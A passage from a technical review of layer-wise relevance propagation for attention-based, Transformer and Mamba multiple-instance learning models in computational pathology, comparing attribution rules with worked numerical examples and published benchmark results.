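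AttnMIL has only one attention layer and one attention head. If its prediction head is linear, the gradient of y with respect to a_k is l_k, and the weighted attention is

max(0, a_k l_k)

This is the fixed-attention score with the negative values removed. In the example it gives 1.20, 0 and 0.05, so the second instance, which cancelled three quarters of the first, would look irrelevant. Achtibat and colleagues also criticise the method in general for being unable to show counter-evidence. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) builds on the first method and restricts it to attention heads that carry important information.

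### When attention itself decides the output

The fixed-attention rule also has a weakness, because it misses the effect an instance can have on a prediction by directing attention to other instances. For example, suppose a self-attention layer has three instances, M, P and N, whose queries, keys and values are single numbers. The model takes its output y from M's position.

In a bag of three instances, M has a query of log 2, or about 0.69, and a key and value of 0. P has a key of 1 and a value of +7, and N has a key of −1 and a value of −7. M's attention scores are 0.69 for P, −0.69 for N and 0 for itself. The softmax turns these into weights of 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7, so M's output is 4 − 1 + 0 = 3. With a query of 0, the weights would all be 1/3 and the output would be 0. With a query of −log 2, the output would be −3. M's query therefore determines the sign of the output, even though its value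 adds nothing to it. On a slide, M might be a patch that shows which organ the tissue comes from, and so which other patches matter.

The fixed-attention rule gives M a score of exactly zero. AttnLRP first assigns half of the output, 1.5, to the values and the other half to the attention weights. The softmax rule converts the weights' half into 0.79 for the attention score of P and 0.50 for that of N. Each attention score is the product of M's query and another instance's key, so M's query receives half of each score's relevance, 0.64 in total. The last column of the table gives the drop in output when an instance's embedding is set to zero, which also makes its query, key and value zero.

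| Instance | Fixed attention | AttnLRP | Gradient times input | Drop in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 0.64 | 2.57 | 3.0 |
| P | 4 | 2.40 | 5.58 | 4.4 |
| N | −1 | −0.25 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 3 | 2.79 | 8.15 | |

The fixed-attention scores sum exactly to the output but give M zero. AttnLRP gives M about a quarter of P's score, although zeroing M has two thirds the effect of zeroing P. Gradient times input comes closest to M's effect, but its scores sum to 8.15 for an output of 3. In a full Transformer, M's embedding would also travel along the residual connection, so fixed attention could give M relevance for its own content, but still none for steering the attention.

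This particular problem can't occur in AttnMIL because no instance supplies a query. An instance can only draw attention away from the others. For example, an instance with a logit of 0 and an attention weight of 0.5 halves the contribution of every other instance but still gets a fixed-attention score of 0.

*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) uses the effect of attention on predictions as a training signal. Its model has two attention networks that share embeddings and a head. One is trained for the correct prediction, while the other has to produce similar attention scores but a different prediction. Since everything else is shared, any difference between the two predictions must come from attention. Even a small shift in attention can change the prediction. In the three-instance bag from the last section, changing the weights from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 changes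 the output from +0.35 to −0.15, although the logits stay the same.

Chraki and colleagues tested the model on synthetic bags of handwritten digits, where they knew which instances supported or contradicted the label. They used the first attention map to find supporting instances and the second to find contradicting ones. On a four-class task, the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over both kinds of instance, was 89.7 per cent, compared with 53.1 for AttnMIL. But AttnMIL has no map of contradicting evidence, so they used its attention in reverse, which is a weak substitute. The signed patch scores of Additive MIL reached 76.8, though this varied widely between runs.

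They also report that removing the most attended instances from breast cancer slides reduced performance more for CAR-MIL than for AttnMIL. How strongly attention drives a prediction therefore depends partly on training. CAR-MIL is trained to be sensitive to changes in attention, so its results don't show that an ordinary AttnMIL model is equally sensitive.

### Experiments comparing the rules

Ali and colleagues (2022) used seven text datasets, one of molecules and one of digit images cut into small regions. They started from an empty input, added the input's parts in order of relevance and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. Fixed attention alone was barely better than gradient times input, scoring higher on six datasets, the same on one and slightly lower on two. Holding constant the scaling factor in layer normalisation, another Transformer component,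 helped much more, adding between 0.005 and 0.083 to the area. Combining the two rules gave the best result on all nine datasets, but fixed attention contributed only 0.001 to 0.015 of the gain. The experiments therefore support the pair of rules more strongly than they support fixed attention alone.

The combination also beat Chefer and colleagues' second method on every dataset. The gap was widest on the digit images, where the combination scored 0.948, the second method 0.426, and a random order 0.324.

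Achtibat and colleagues (2024) found that AttnLRP outperformed fixed attention. They removed words from a text in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two output curves. On Wikipedia text, LLaMa 2 scored 7.85 with fixed attention and 10.93 with AttnLRP. About half of this gain came from the attention rules, which alone raised the score to 9.49. The rest came from AttnLRP's treatment of products in other layers. On question answering with the larger model Mixtral, the word ranked most relevant was part of the correct answer 50 per cent of the time with fixed attention, 70 per cent with the new attention rules and 96 per cent with all of AttnLRP. Chefer and colleagues' second method also beat fixed attention on this task, at 91 per cent.

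The choice mattered much less on images. For a vision Transformer, which reads an image as a sequence of patches, fixed attention scored 6.06 and AttnLRP 6.19. Switching from LRP-epsilon to LRP-gamma in the linear layers had a far larger effect, raising the fixed-attention score from 2.53 to 6.06. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision Transformers when speed is a priority.

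Two studies from 2025 made the case for AttnLRP less clear. Arras and colleagues used about 29,000 sentences in which a language model had to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb. The right explanation is known because the verb has to agree with its subject. They measured how often each method ranked the subject among the two most relevant words. AttnLRP did better on BERT and Llama 3 models, while fixed attention did better on GPT-2 models, and they could not explain the difference.

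*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) compared relevance with the change in BERT's output when each word was masked in turn. On short film reviews (SST), relevance had a correlation of 0.52 with these changes when attention was treated as constant, and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On longer reviews (IMDB), the two methods had almost the same correlation. Treating attention as constant helped most in the middle and later layers. The paper suggests that AttnLRP's softmax rule relies on local slopes, which can poorly predict the effect of removing a word entirely.

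| Study | Model and measure | Fixed attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achtibat and colleagues | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia, area between curves | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Achtibat and colleagues | Vision Transformer (ViT-B-16), area between curves | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| Arras and colleagues | BERT base, subject in top two | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Arras and colleagues | GPT-2 small, subject in top two | 0.74 | 0.71 |
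| Arras and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, subject in top two | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| You and colleagues | BERT, SST, correlation with masking | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| You and colleagues | BERT, IMDB, correlation with masking | 0.26 | 0.25 |

You et al. also found that the equal split can give different explanations for networks that compute the same function. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies the first two numbers first, the split gives them 6 each and the third 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the split gives them 6 each and the first 12. When You et al. built two equivalent attention networks without a softmax and trained them on digit images, the networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

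Both rules were still in use in 2026. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists a new method, DAVE, that holds attention fixed, while *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the AttnLRP rules. *HiLRP* (2026) combines the two approaches for vision Transformers. It splits relevance equally between the factors of a matrix product but holds the softmax denominator and any sigmoid gates constant.

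None of these experiments compared the rules on a multiple-instance model. Hense and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed in both AttnMIL and TransMIL, relying on the results of Ali and colleagues. The nearest evidence comes from vision Transformers, which also work on image patches. In the three that Achtibat and colleagues tested, AttnLRP's advantage was only 1 to 3 per cent. But those models process at most about 200 patches from one photograph, not thousands from a slide, and the tests scored pixels rather than whole patches.

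## How is relevance traced through the layers below the pooling step?

AttnMIL combines instances only in the pooling layer, so LRP gives each instance a score as soon as it has propagated relevance back through that layer. TransMIL and MambaMIL mix the instances' embeddings before pooling. Part of one patch's contribution therefore ends up in the embeddings at other patches' positions, and LRP has to trace it back through the mixing layers to the original patch.

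### Down through TransMIL

Pathologists often compare different areas of a slide before they reach a diagnosis, so Shao, Bian and colleagues (2021) designed *TransMIL* to let every patch influence every other. The model treats each patch embedding as a token, the Transformer term for one vector in a sequence. The extra summary vector that its head reads is a learned token called the class token. The model repeats a few patches so that the patch tokens fill a square grid. A slide with 8,800 patches, about the average in CAMELYON-16, needs 36 repeats to fill a 94-by-94 grid.

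The tokens go through a self-attention layer, a position layer that runs small convolutions over the grid, and a second self-attention layer. A residual connection adds each self-attention layer's input to its output. Finally, the model applies layer normalisation to the class token and passes it to the head.

LRP takes these steps in reverse. The head uses only the class token, so at the top of the model the class token has all the relevance. Below the layer normalisation, which needs its own rule, LRP reaches the residual connection of the second self-attention layer. This is a sum, so LRP-0 applies. If a feature of the class token has the value 3, with 2 from the residual connection and 1 from attention, its relevance is split two to one between them.

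The attention share is the first relevance to reach the patches. For one attention head, the output at the class token is o = Σ_k p_k v_k, where p_k is the attention weight on token k and v_k is that token's value vector. The fixed-attention rule gives

R(v_kd) = (p_k v_kd / o_d) · R(o_d)

This is the AttnMIL rule applied to values instead of embeddings. Because the value v_k is a linear function of token k, an ordinary LRP rule for linear layers propagates the relevance from v_k to the token. As before, queries and keys receive no relevance.

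TransMIL's attention weights, however, can be negative. Exact self-attention over 8,837 tokens would need about 78 million weights per head, so Shao and colleagues use the Nyström method, which approximates the full matrix by a product of three smaller ones. The middle one is a pseudoinverse, which can contain negative numbers, so the product can too. The fixed-attention rule still works because it only requires the weights to be constants, but a token with a negative weight receives relevance of the opposite sign to what its value alone would suggest.

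LRP next passes through the position layer. Its convolutions are three, five and seven cells wide, so LRP spreads a token's relevance over neighbours up to three rows and columns away in the grid. Patches in adjacent rows may come from quite different parts of the tissue, because the software discards the background and writes the remaining patches into the grid row by row.

In the first self-attention layer, LRP repeats the attention step for every token, not just the class token, and distributes each patch token's relevance to all the others. The last step is the input projection, the small trainable layer after the encoder, where Hense and colleagues use LRP-epsilon as in other linear layers. LRP adds the relevance of a repeated patch to that of the original. The scores exclude any relevance assigned to the class token's starting vector or the position layer's biases, because it belongs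 to no patch.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues use the name TransMIL for Transformer-based models in general and note that their model may differ in part from the original, so their TransMIL results don't necessarily involve the position layer or the Nyström weights.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the features of each token to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. For a token u with D features, the normalised features are

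n_d = (u_d − mean(u)) / √(var(u) + ε)

Learned weights usually follow, which LRP can treat as a separate linear layer.

Gradient times input fails badly here. Doubling every feature of the token doubles the numerator and very nearly doubles the denominator, so the output hardly changes. The sum of gradient times input over the features measures the effect of exactly this kind of proportional change, so it is close to zero. Ali and colleagues prove that the fraction of relevance that survives the layer is

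1 − var(u) / (var(u) + ε)

When relevance passes down through a normalisation layer with a variance of 1 and ε at 0.00001, the positive and negative shares nearly cancel, leaving a total of about one part in 100,000 of the relevance that entered. In TransMIL, the last normalisation sits directly below the head with no residual path around it, so the shares would nearly cancel there whatever the model's output.

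The repair is to treat the square root as a constant in the backward pass. Only the subtraction of the mean and a multiplication by a fixed number remain, and both are linear. The number cancels from the fraction, which leaves

R(u_d) = Σ_e [u_d (δ_de − 1/D) / Σ_f u_f (δ_fe − 1/D)] · R(n_e)

where δ_de is 1 if d and e are the same feature and 0 otherwise. Ali and colleagues checked the effect on two trained models by comparing the sum of all scores with the output. With this rule and fixed attention, the two agreed closely. With plain gradient times input on the digit images, they were almost anticorrelated.

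Both xMIL papers (the 2024 original and the 2026 follow-up) print a formula that averages one feature over all the tokens in the sequence, whereas standard layer normalisation averages all the features of one token. The indexing comes from Ali and colleagues, who define N in their rule as the number of tokens. Their proof holds whichever set of numbers the layer averages, but the choice would affect any software that followed the printed formula.

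In one example, the class token is (3, 1), the patch token is (1, 3) and the head has weights (2, 1). Normalising over features turns the class token into (1, −1), so the head outputs 2 − 1 = 1. Normalising over tokens happens to give the same class token, so both versions of the rule start with relevances of 2 and −1.

| Version of the rule | Class token | Patch token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over features | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
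| Average over tokens | 3.5 | −2.5 | 1.0 |

With standard layer normalisation, the patch token has no effect on this output, so its relevance should be zero. The token version gives it −2.5. A conservation check would not detect the error because the relevances add up to 1 in both versions.

The published scores are probably unaffected. Hense and colleagues write that in practice they detach the standard deviation, so the software treats it as a constant when differentiating the model. The derivative then follows whatever average the model computes.

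### Token relevance and instance scores

After a self-attention layer, the token at position k is no longer a description of instance k alone. Its relevance can differ from the instance's score even in sign, as a bag of two instances shows. Let their embeddings be single numbers, 6 and −2. One self-attention layer with a residual connection processes them, and the model's output is the average of the two resulting tokens. The first position has attention weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on the two instances, and the second has 0.75 and 0.25. The tokens are then

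- 6 + (0.5 × 6) + (0.5 × −2) = 8 at the first position
- −2 + (0.75 × 6) + (0.25 × −2) = 2 at the second

The output is 5, which LRP divides between the two tokens as relevances of 4 and 1. It then divides each token's relevance among the instances in proportion to their contributions to that token. The first token's value of 8 is the sum of 9 from instance 1 and −1 from instance 2, and the second token's value of 2 is the sum of 4.5 from instance 1 and −2.5 from instance 2.

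| Position | Embedding | Token after the layer | Token relevance | Instance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6.75 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | −1.75 |
| Sum | | | 5 | 5 |

The second token has positive relevance only because it received so much from the first instance. A heatmap of token relevance would mark the second patch as evidence for the class, although this patch lowered the output.

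Hense and colleagues write that the instance scores "are the same at any layer of the model". Conservation guarantees this for the total, but for single instances it holds only in layers that process each patch separately. The encoder and the input projection are such layers, if one ignores what their biases absorb. The claim therefore justifies stopping at the encoder's output, which is what Hense and colleagues use it for. It fails inside TransMIL, where every patch token has a relevance of zero at the top. A heatmap therefore has to use the relevance at the input of the aggregation model or below.

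The same example shows how LRP relates to attention rollout, the usual way to get an attention heatmap from a Transformer. Like Chefer and colleagues' second method, rollout multiplies matrices across layers, but it uses no gradients and averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix to account for the residual connection. Averaged over the two output positions, rollout gives the instances weights of 0.5625 and 0.4375. Multiplying these by the embeddings, and by 2 because rollout halves the sum of the two paths, gives the LRP scores of 6.75 and −1.75. So in this simplified layer the score is again an attention weight times what the instance contributes, as a_k l_k is in AttnMIL. A real TransMIL also has value matrices and normalisation, so multiplying rollout weights by embeddings no longer gives the LRP scores.

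### The Mamba layer in MambaMIL

MambaMIL passes the embeddings through a Mamba layer and then pools them by attention. Its computation grows linearly with bag size, as TransMIL's does, but it doesn't approximate self-attention. At the pooling layer, the fixed-attention rule assigns a share of the output to each token from the Mamba layer. LRP then has to propagate these shares back through the Mamba layer to the instances.

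Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues take their rules for the layers below the pooling step from *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024), which covers language models and photographs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied gradient times input to each component of a Mamba layer and found three components where it breaks conservation of relevance.

The simplest case is the activation function SiLU, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid, f(x) = x · sigm(x). Differentiating both factors adds an extra term, so gradient times input no longer equals the output. For x = 2, the output is 1.76 but gradient times input is 2.18. For x = −2, the output is −0.24 but gradient times input is +0.18, which has the wrong sign. MambaLRP treats the sigmoid as a constant, so the relevance passes through unchanged.

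At the centre of the layer is the selective state-space step. It reads the tokens in order and updates a running state m_t:

m_t = A_t m_{t−1} + B_t x_t

o_t = C_t m_t

Here x_t is the input at position t and o_t is the output. The matrices A_t, B_t and C_t set how much of the old state to keep, how much of the new input to add and how to read the result. The model computes these matrices from the input, which makes them "selective" and also causes conservation to fail. MambaLRP treats all three as constants, so each output becomes a weighted sum of the inputs so far. For example, if A is 0.5 and B and C are 1 at every step, the inputs 4, −1 and 2 give the states 4, 1 and 2.5. LRP divides the last output, 2.5, among the inputs as 1, −0.5 and 2.

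Holding the matrices constant has the same weakness as holding attention constant. A patch that causes A_t to drop to almost zero erases what the state held from all earlier patches but gets no relevance for doing so.

Reading order also affects the scores. If the layer reads in one direction, a patch can influence only its own position and later ones, so the last patch can receive relevance only from its own token. A slide has no natural reading order, and both the prediction and the scores may depend on how the software lists the patches. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues examined how far back relevance reaches in 127 documents of up to 8,192 tokens. When predicting the next word in a summary, a Mamba language model relied mostly on the last few tokens, though some relevant tokens were much further back. This should be less of a problem for MambaMIL because it pools the tokens from every position.

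The third component is the gate, which a second branch of the layer computes from the same input. The layer multiplies the gate by the output of the state-space branch. Once the other two repairs are in place, both factors are linear in the input, so gradient times input counts the product twice. MambaLRP halves the result, which gives each branch half of the relevance. AttnLRP uses the same equal split for attention. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried treating the gate as a constant, the counterpart of the fixed-attention rule, but this did worse. On the area between curves, the measure that Achtibat and colleagues used, the constant gate scored 1.58 on film reviews and 3.59 on photographs, compared with 1.98 and 4.72 for the equal split.

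They then switched off one repair at a time:

| Rules in use | Film reviews (SST-2) | Photographs (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without the state-space rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The results depend almost entirely on the state-space rule. On photographs, plain gradient times input scored −0.018, no better than a random order, and an attention-based method built for Mamba scored 2.676. Using LRP-gamma in the convolutions raised the score only from 4.684 to 4.715, and using it in the linear layers as well lowered it to 4.196. By contrast, LRP-gamma more than doubled the score for the vision Transformer that Achtibat and colleagues tested.

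Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues' state-space formulas differ slightly from those of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. One computes the output from the previous state instead of the current one. Another has a denominator that multiplies A by the new input instead of the previous state, so the shares no longer add up to 1. In the last step of the example above, the old state should get 20 per cent of the relevance and the new input 80 per cent, but the printed formula gives the old state about 17 per cent. These look like misprints. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues say they follow MambaLRP and treat the matrices as constants, and software that does this never evaluates the fractions.

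### Through the encoder to the pixels

Pathology studies usually trace relevance back only as far as the output of the frozen encoder. The encoder processes each patch separately, so propagating relevance through it would only divide each patch's score among that patch's own pixels. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues therefore explain only the head and the aggregation model.

Detail inside an instance matters more for blood cells. In *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images*, Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues (2023) studied the diagnosis of acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), a blood cancer, from microscope images. Each bag is one patient's blood smear, and each instance is one white blood cell. Attention pooling can identify the important cells, but a haematologist may also want to know whether the model used the nucleus, the granules or the background.

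They used two datasets. DeepAPL has 106 patients, 34 of whom have the acute promyelocytic subtype of leukaemia. The other, their own, has 81,214 cells in smears from 242 people, each with one of four genetic subtypes or none. The models' accuracy was 65 per cent on the first dataset and 68 per cent on the second, which has five classes.

Sadafi and colleagues used the LRP-epsilon rule for the classifier and the attention mechanism, LRP-gamma for the convolutional encoder, and the z-box rule for the first layer. Applying LRP-epsilon to the attention mechanism suggests that relevance also flows into the attention network, which xMIL-LRP does not allow.

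The z-box rule exists because pixels differ from hidden neurons. A black pixel has the value 0, so LRP-0 would give it no relevance even if its darkness mattered. The z-box rule measures each pixel against the ends of the allowed range, lo and hi:

R_i = Σ_j [(x_i w_ij − lo · w_ij⁺ − hi · w_ij⁻) / Σ_m (x_m w_mj − lo · w_mj⁺ − hi · w_mj⁻)] · R_j

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts of a weight. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a black pixel with a weight of −2 contributes 0 − 0 + 2 = 2, because a bright pixel there would have lowered the neuron's value. Contributions are never negative under this rule, so negative relevance at a pixel always comes from a neuron that already had negative relevance.

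Sadafi and colleagues compared LRP with Grad-CAM and with two methods, IBA and InputIBA, that add noise to find out which information the prediction needs. In one test, they inserted or deleted pixels in order of importance and recorded the output. In another, called ROAR, they removed the supposedly important pixels from the dataset, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell.

No method did best in every comparison. Grad-CAM did best on DeepAPL in both tests, even though it sometimes highlighted background at the edge of the image. On the larger dataset, LRP and InputIBA did best at insertion and deletion. The ROAR result for LRP on that dataset is unclear, because Sadafi and colleagues rank LRP among the two best methods in the figure caption but describe it as similar to random in the discussion. They suspect that the metric may be partly to blame.

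They also asked a medical expert to mark the important structures in a small subset of cells. LRP mostly highlighted the white blood cell and its nucleus. In the examples shown, all four methods agreed with the expert on the first two cells but only sometimes on the rest. Because the models misdiagnose about a third of patients, a mismatch could mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the model used the wrong part of the cell.

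## When do the instance scores stop adding up to the output?

Hense and colleagues state that the instance scores of xMIL-LRP add up to the model's output, Σ_k r_k = y. This holds only if every layer passes on all the relevance it receives and everything fed into a layer comes from the patches. Most trained networks violate the second condition because they add learned constants, and some common LRP rules violate the first.

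Bach and colleagues describe layers that LRP can handle directly. In these layers, each input makes its own contribution, and a function such as the ReLU acts on the sum of the contributions. Linear layers work this way, but attention doesn't, so it needs its own rule.

### The head's bias

The three-instance bag from the earlier example has attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and logits of 2, −3 and 0.5. Giving the head a bias of b = −0.5 lowers the output from 0.35 to −0.15, so the model now predicts against the class. There are at least three ways to treat the bias.

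One is to keep it apart, as an extra input with its own relevance. The scores are then a_k l_k as before, and they sum to y − b. Another is to leave the bias out of the denominator, so that the features of z share the whole output between them:

R(z_d) = (w_d z_d / w · z) · y

r_k = a_k l_k · y / (y − b)

The third is to spread it by attention. Since the attention weights sum to 1, b equals Σ_k a_k b, and each instance can take its part:

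r_k = a_k (l_k + b)

| Convention | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Sum (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias kept apart | +1.20 | −0.90 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| Bias left out of the denominator | −0.51 | +0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Bias spread by attention | +0.90 | −1.05 | 0 | −0.15 |

The model is the same in every row. Leaving the bias out multiplies every score by −0.15/0.35, or about −0.43, so the ranking of the patches reverses and a patch with a logit of −3 appears as evidence for the class. This happens whenever the bias changes the sign of the output, because y and y − b then have opposite signs. The scores also become very large when w · z is close to zero. With w · z = 0.01 and the same bias, the factor is −49.

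Another reason to avoid this convention is that it can change the instance scores even when the predicted probabilities stay the same. In a model with a softmax over classes, adding 1 to every class's bias changes no probability. In the example, it would raise b to 0.5 and y to 0.85, and the first instance's score would rise from −0.51 to +2.91.

Choosing between the other two is harder. Spreading the bias by attention has a simple interpretation, because l_k + b is what the model would output for a bag holding only instance k. Keeping the bias apart shows what the patches contributed beyond the constant. But an equivalent network can have its bias in a different place. Suppose the layer below the pooling subtracts 0.5 from the first feature of every embedding, the attention network compensates so that the attention weights stay the same, and the head has no bias. This model gives the same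 output as before for every bag, but a_k l_k is now 0.90, −1.05 and 0 (the last row of the table). Moving one bias is enough to change the scores here, and You et al. note earlier findings that LRP can give different scores for equivalent networks with ReLU and batch-normalisation layers.

In regression, the convention for handling the bias affects whether a reference value changes the patch scores. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues retrain their DNA-repair model to predict the difference from the cutoff of 42. Subtracting 42 from a trained linear head's output would change only its bias, so no patch's score would change if the bias were kept separate. Retraining lets the embeddings and head weights adapt to the cutoff, but training could still put most of the shift into the bias.

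### Biases in the published rules

Hense et al. and Jamshidi Idaji et al. give a formula for linear layers that has no separate bias term and whose denominator is ε plus a sum over the inputs. If that sum includes the bias as a weight on an input fixed at 1, the bias receives its own share of the relevance. If the sum covers only the real inputs, the bias is left out of the denominator and the signs of the scores can flip. The statement that the scores sum to y fits the second reading, or a model without biases.

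Gradient-based software automatically keeps the bias's relevance separate from the inputs' relevance, because it multiplies each input by its gradient and the bias has no input. Ali and colleagues compute LRP this way, as does *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies it to forecasting models. Hense and colleagues implement their layer-normalisation rule the same way, which suggests but does not prove that they also treat linear layers this way. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* deliberately drops the bias's relevance, on the grounds that a constant carries no information specific to the input.

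Relevance can also be lost to biases below the pooling layer. The trainable projection between the frozen encoder and the pooling usually has a bias, whose share of the relevance disappears when LRP goes from h_k down to the encoder's output. Suppose this projection adds 1 to the first feature of every embedding and all its ReLUs are active. With the head's bias kept separate, the scores at the encoder's output are a_k (l_k − 1), or 0.60, −1.20 and −0.05. The third instance's score changes from slightly positive at h_k to slightly negative. Since the projection handles each patch separately, software can return the lost share to the patch it came from, or stop at h_k.

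### Small denominators

LRP-epsilon loses relevance even without a bias. The head keeps a fraction |y| / (|y| + ε) of the relevance, which is 94 per cent for an output of −0.15 with ε = 0.01. Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues used ε = 1 in the classification layer of their tissue classifiers (*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, 2020). With that value, an output of 4 keeps 80 per cent of its relevance and an output of 0.15 keeps 13 per cent. They rescaled their heatmaps to run from −1 to 1, which hides a loss that is uniform across the image. The loss would matter when comparing raw scores between a confident and an uncertain prediction. In deeper layers, the loss differs from neuron to neuron, so it can also change the balance between patches.

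The sign of ε matters too. Bach and colleagues subtract ε when the sum is negative, so the denominator always moves away from zero. Hense and colleagues and Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues always add it in their printed formulas. With ε = 0.01, adding it to a sum of −0.15 gives −0.14, which inflates the relevance by 7 per cent, and adding it to a sum of −0.01 leads to division by zero. Below an active ReLU, the sum is positive if it includes the bias, so this can't happen there, but the final output of a head can easily be negative.

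A less obvious problem with LRP-gamma is that it was designed for inputs that are never negative, such as ReLU outputs, where a positive weight always means a positive contribution. Transformer tokens have features of both signs. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 1, no bias, inputs −2 and −1, and weights −2 and 3 receives contributions of 4 and −3, which sum to 1. LRP-gamma strengthens the positive weight, which here produces the negative contribution.

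| γ | Denominator | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 16 | −15 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −8 | 9 |

At γ = 1/3 the denominator is zero, and above that the relevances have the wrong signs. The two relevances add up to 1 in every row, so a conservation check would not detect the error. Strengthening positive contributions instead of positive weights avoids the problem. At γ = 0.25 the contributions would become 5 and −3, and the relevances 2.5 and −1.5. Hense and colleagues use LRP-epsilon in their linear layers, so the problem affects only users who switch to LRP-gamma.

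### Class token, position layer and Nyström attention

In TransMIL, some relevance goes to the class token's starting vector, which is the same for every slide. Suppose a feature of the final class token has the value 3, with 1.5 from the starting vector and 1.5 from the patches. The starting vector then receives half of that feature's relevance. On another slide, where the patches added 4.5, it would receive only a quarter. The starting vector therefore behaves like a bias whose share of the relevance varies between slides, and a heatmap may be fainter only because the starting vector received more.

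Position embeddings raise a similar issue. Many Transformers add a learned vector to each token to mark its place in the sequence. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, prove that LRP violates conservation in these models if it ignores the relevance of those vectors. They divide the relevance of each summed token between its patch and position parts in proportion to their values. If the patch contributes 3 to a feature and the position contributes 1, the position gets a quarter of the relevance, which they add to the score of the token at that position. Their final score counts only positive contributions, so it would need changes to serve as a signed instance score. Ali and colleagues avoided losing this relevance in their conservation check by treating the patch and position vectors as one input.

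This remedy doesn't apply directly to TransMIL, whose position layer has no position vectors and loses relevance only to the biases of its convolutions.

Nyström attention compares tokens with a small number of landmarks, each the average of a run of consecutive tokens, and builds an approximate attention matrix from these comparisons. If this matrix is held constant, relevance is still conserved even when the rows do not sum exactly to 1. But each patch also contributes to a landmark, which affects how much attention other patches get. The fixed-attention rule assigns the patch no relevance for this effect, which distorts the scores. Reordering the patches changes the landmarks, so it can change both the output and the scores.

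Negative weights can also make an attention layer's output small by cancellation. With weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3 on values of 1, 1 and 4, the output is 0.1, and the three shares are 8, 5 and −12 times its relevance. If the layers above use LRP-0 or a gradient-based implementation, the output's relevance is proportional to 0.1, so the scores stay moderate. Rules that break this proportionality, such as LRP-gamma, can make the scores very large.

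### Structures without a settled rule

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) points out that the usual practice needs a new rule for every new type of module, and that the number of types is unlimited. It proposes rules for elementary operations such as addition and multiplication, so that software can handle any module built from them. This lets software compute scores for almost any multiple-instance model. The scores may still not be sensible, since they can depend on how the designer arranged the operations, as in the product of three numbers that You and colleagues used.

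One example is hard top-k selection, where a model ranks the patches, keeps the best k and discards the rest. LRP would assign all relevance to the kept patches, in effect treating the selection as fixed. If a model averages the two highest of the logits 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, the output is 1.95 and the scores are 1.00, 0.95 and 0. Removing the first patch lowers the output by only 0.10, because the third takes its place.

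When a model groups patches into clusters and pools each cluster separately, LRP would treat each patch's cluster as given. If the model averages within two clusters of 10 and 1,000 patches and then averages the two results, each patch has a weight of 1/20 in the small cluster and 1/2,000 in the large one. Two patches with equal logits, one from each cluster, would have scores that differ a hundredfold, but the clustering step that caused the difference would get no relevance. CLAM (Lu, Williamson and colleagues, 2021), a variant of AttnMIL, uses clustering only as an additional training task and not in the final prediction, so LRP can ignore it.

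DSMIL, which Li, Li and Eliceiri proposed in 2021, has two streams. One finds the critical instance, the patch with the highest logit. The other pools all patches, weighting each by its similarity to the critical instance. The model then averages the two outputs. Suppose both streams use the same head, without a bias, and the attention weights are those of the three-instance bag. The output is (2 + 0.35)/2 = 1.175, and the fixed-attention rule gives scores of 1.60, −0.45 and 0.025, which add up to the output. But the attention weights of the other two instances also depend on the first. LRP would give the first instance no relevance for this effect, and would treat it as the critical instance regardless of changes to the others.

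Normalisation across the bag is the most treacherous of these structures. A model may subtract from each embedding the mean embedding of the whole slide before it applies attention pooling. (Dividing by the standard deviation adds nothing to the argument, so let it be 1.) The output is then

y = Σ_k a_k (l_k − mean(l)) = Σ_k (a_k − 1/K) l_k

This suggests two rules. The first form holds the mean constant and scores an instance by how far its logit lies from the average. The second treats the subtraction as an ordinary linear layer. In the three-instance bag, where the output is now 0.52, the rules give:

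| Rule | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean held constant | +1.30 | −0.85 | +0.07 |
| Subtraction treated as linear | +0.53 | +0.10 | −0.12 |

Both sets of scores sum to the output, but they disagree on the sign of the second and third instances. Under the linear rule, a patch with below-average attention gets the opposite sign to its logit, because it affects the output more by shifting the mean than through its own place in the pool. This is arithmetically valid, but it is probably not what a pathologist would expect a red patch to mean. A third option would be a first-order approximation of the function, which Bach and colleagues suggest for layers that normalise a neuron by its neighbours.

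### Checking the sums

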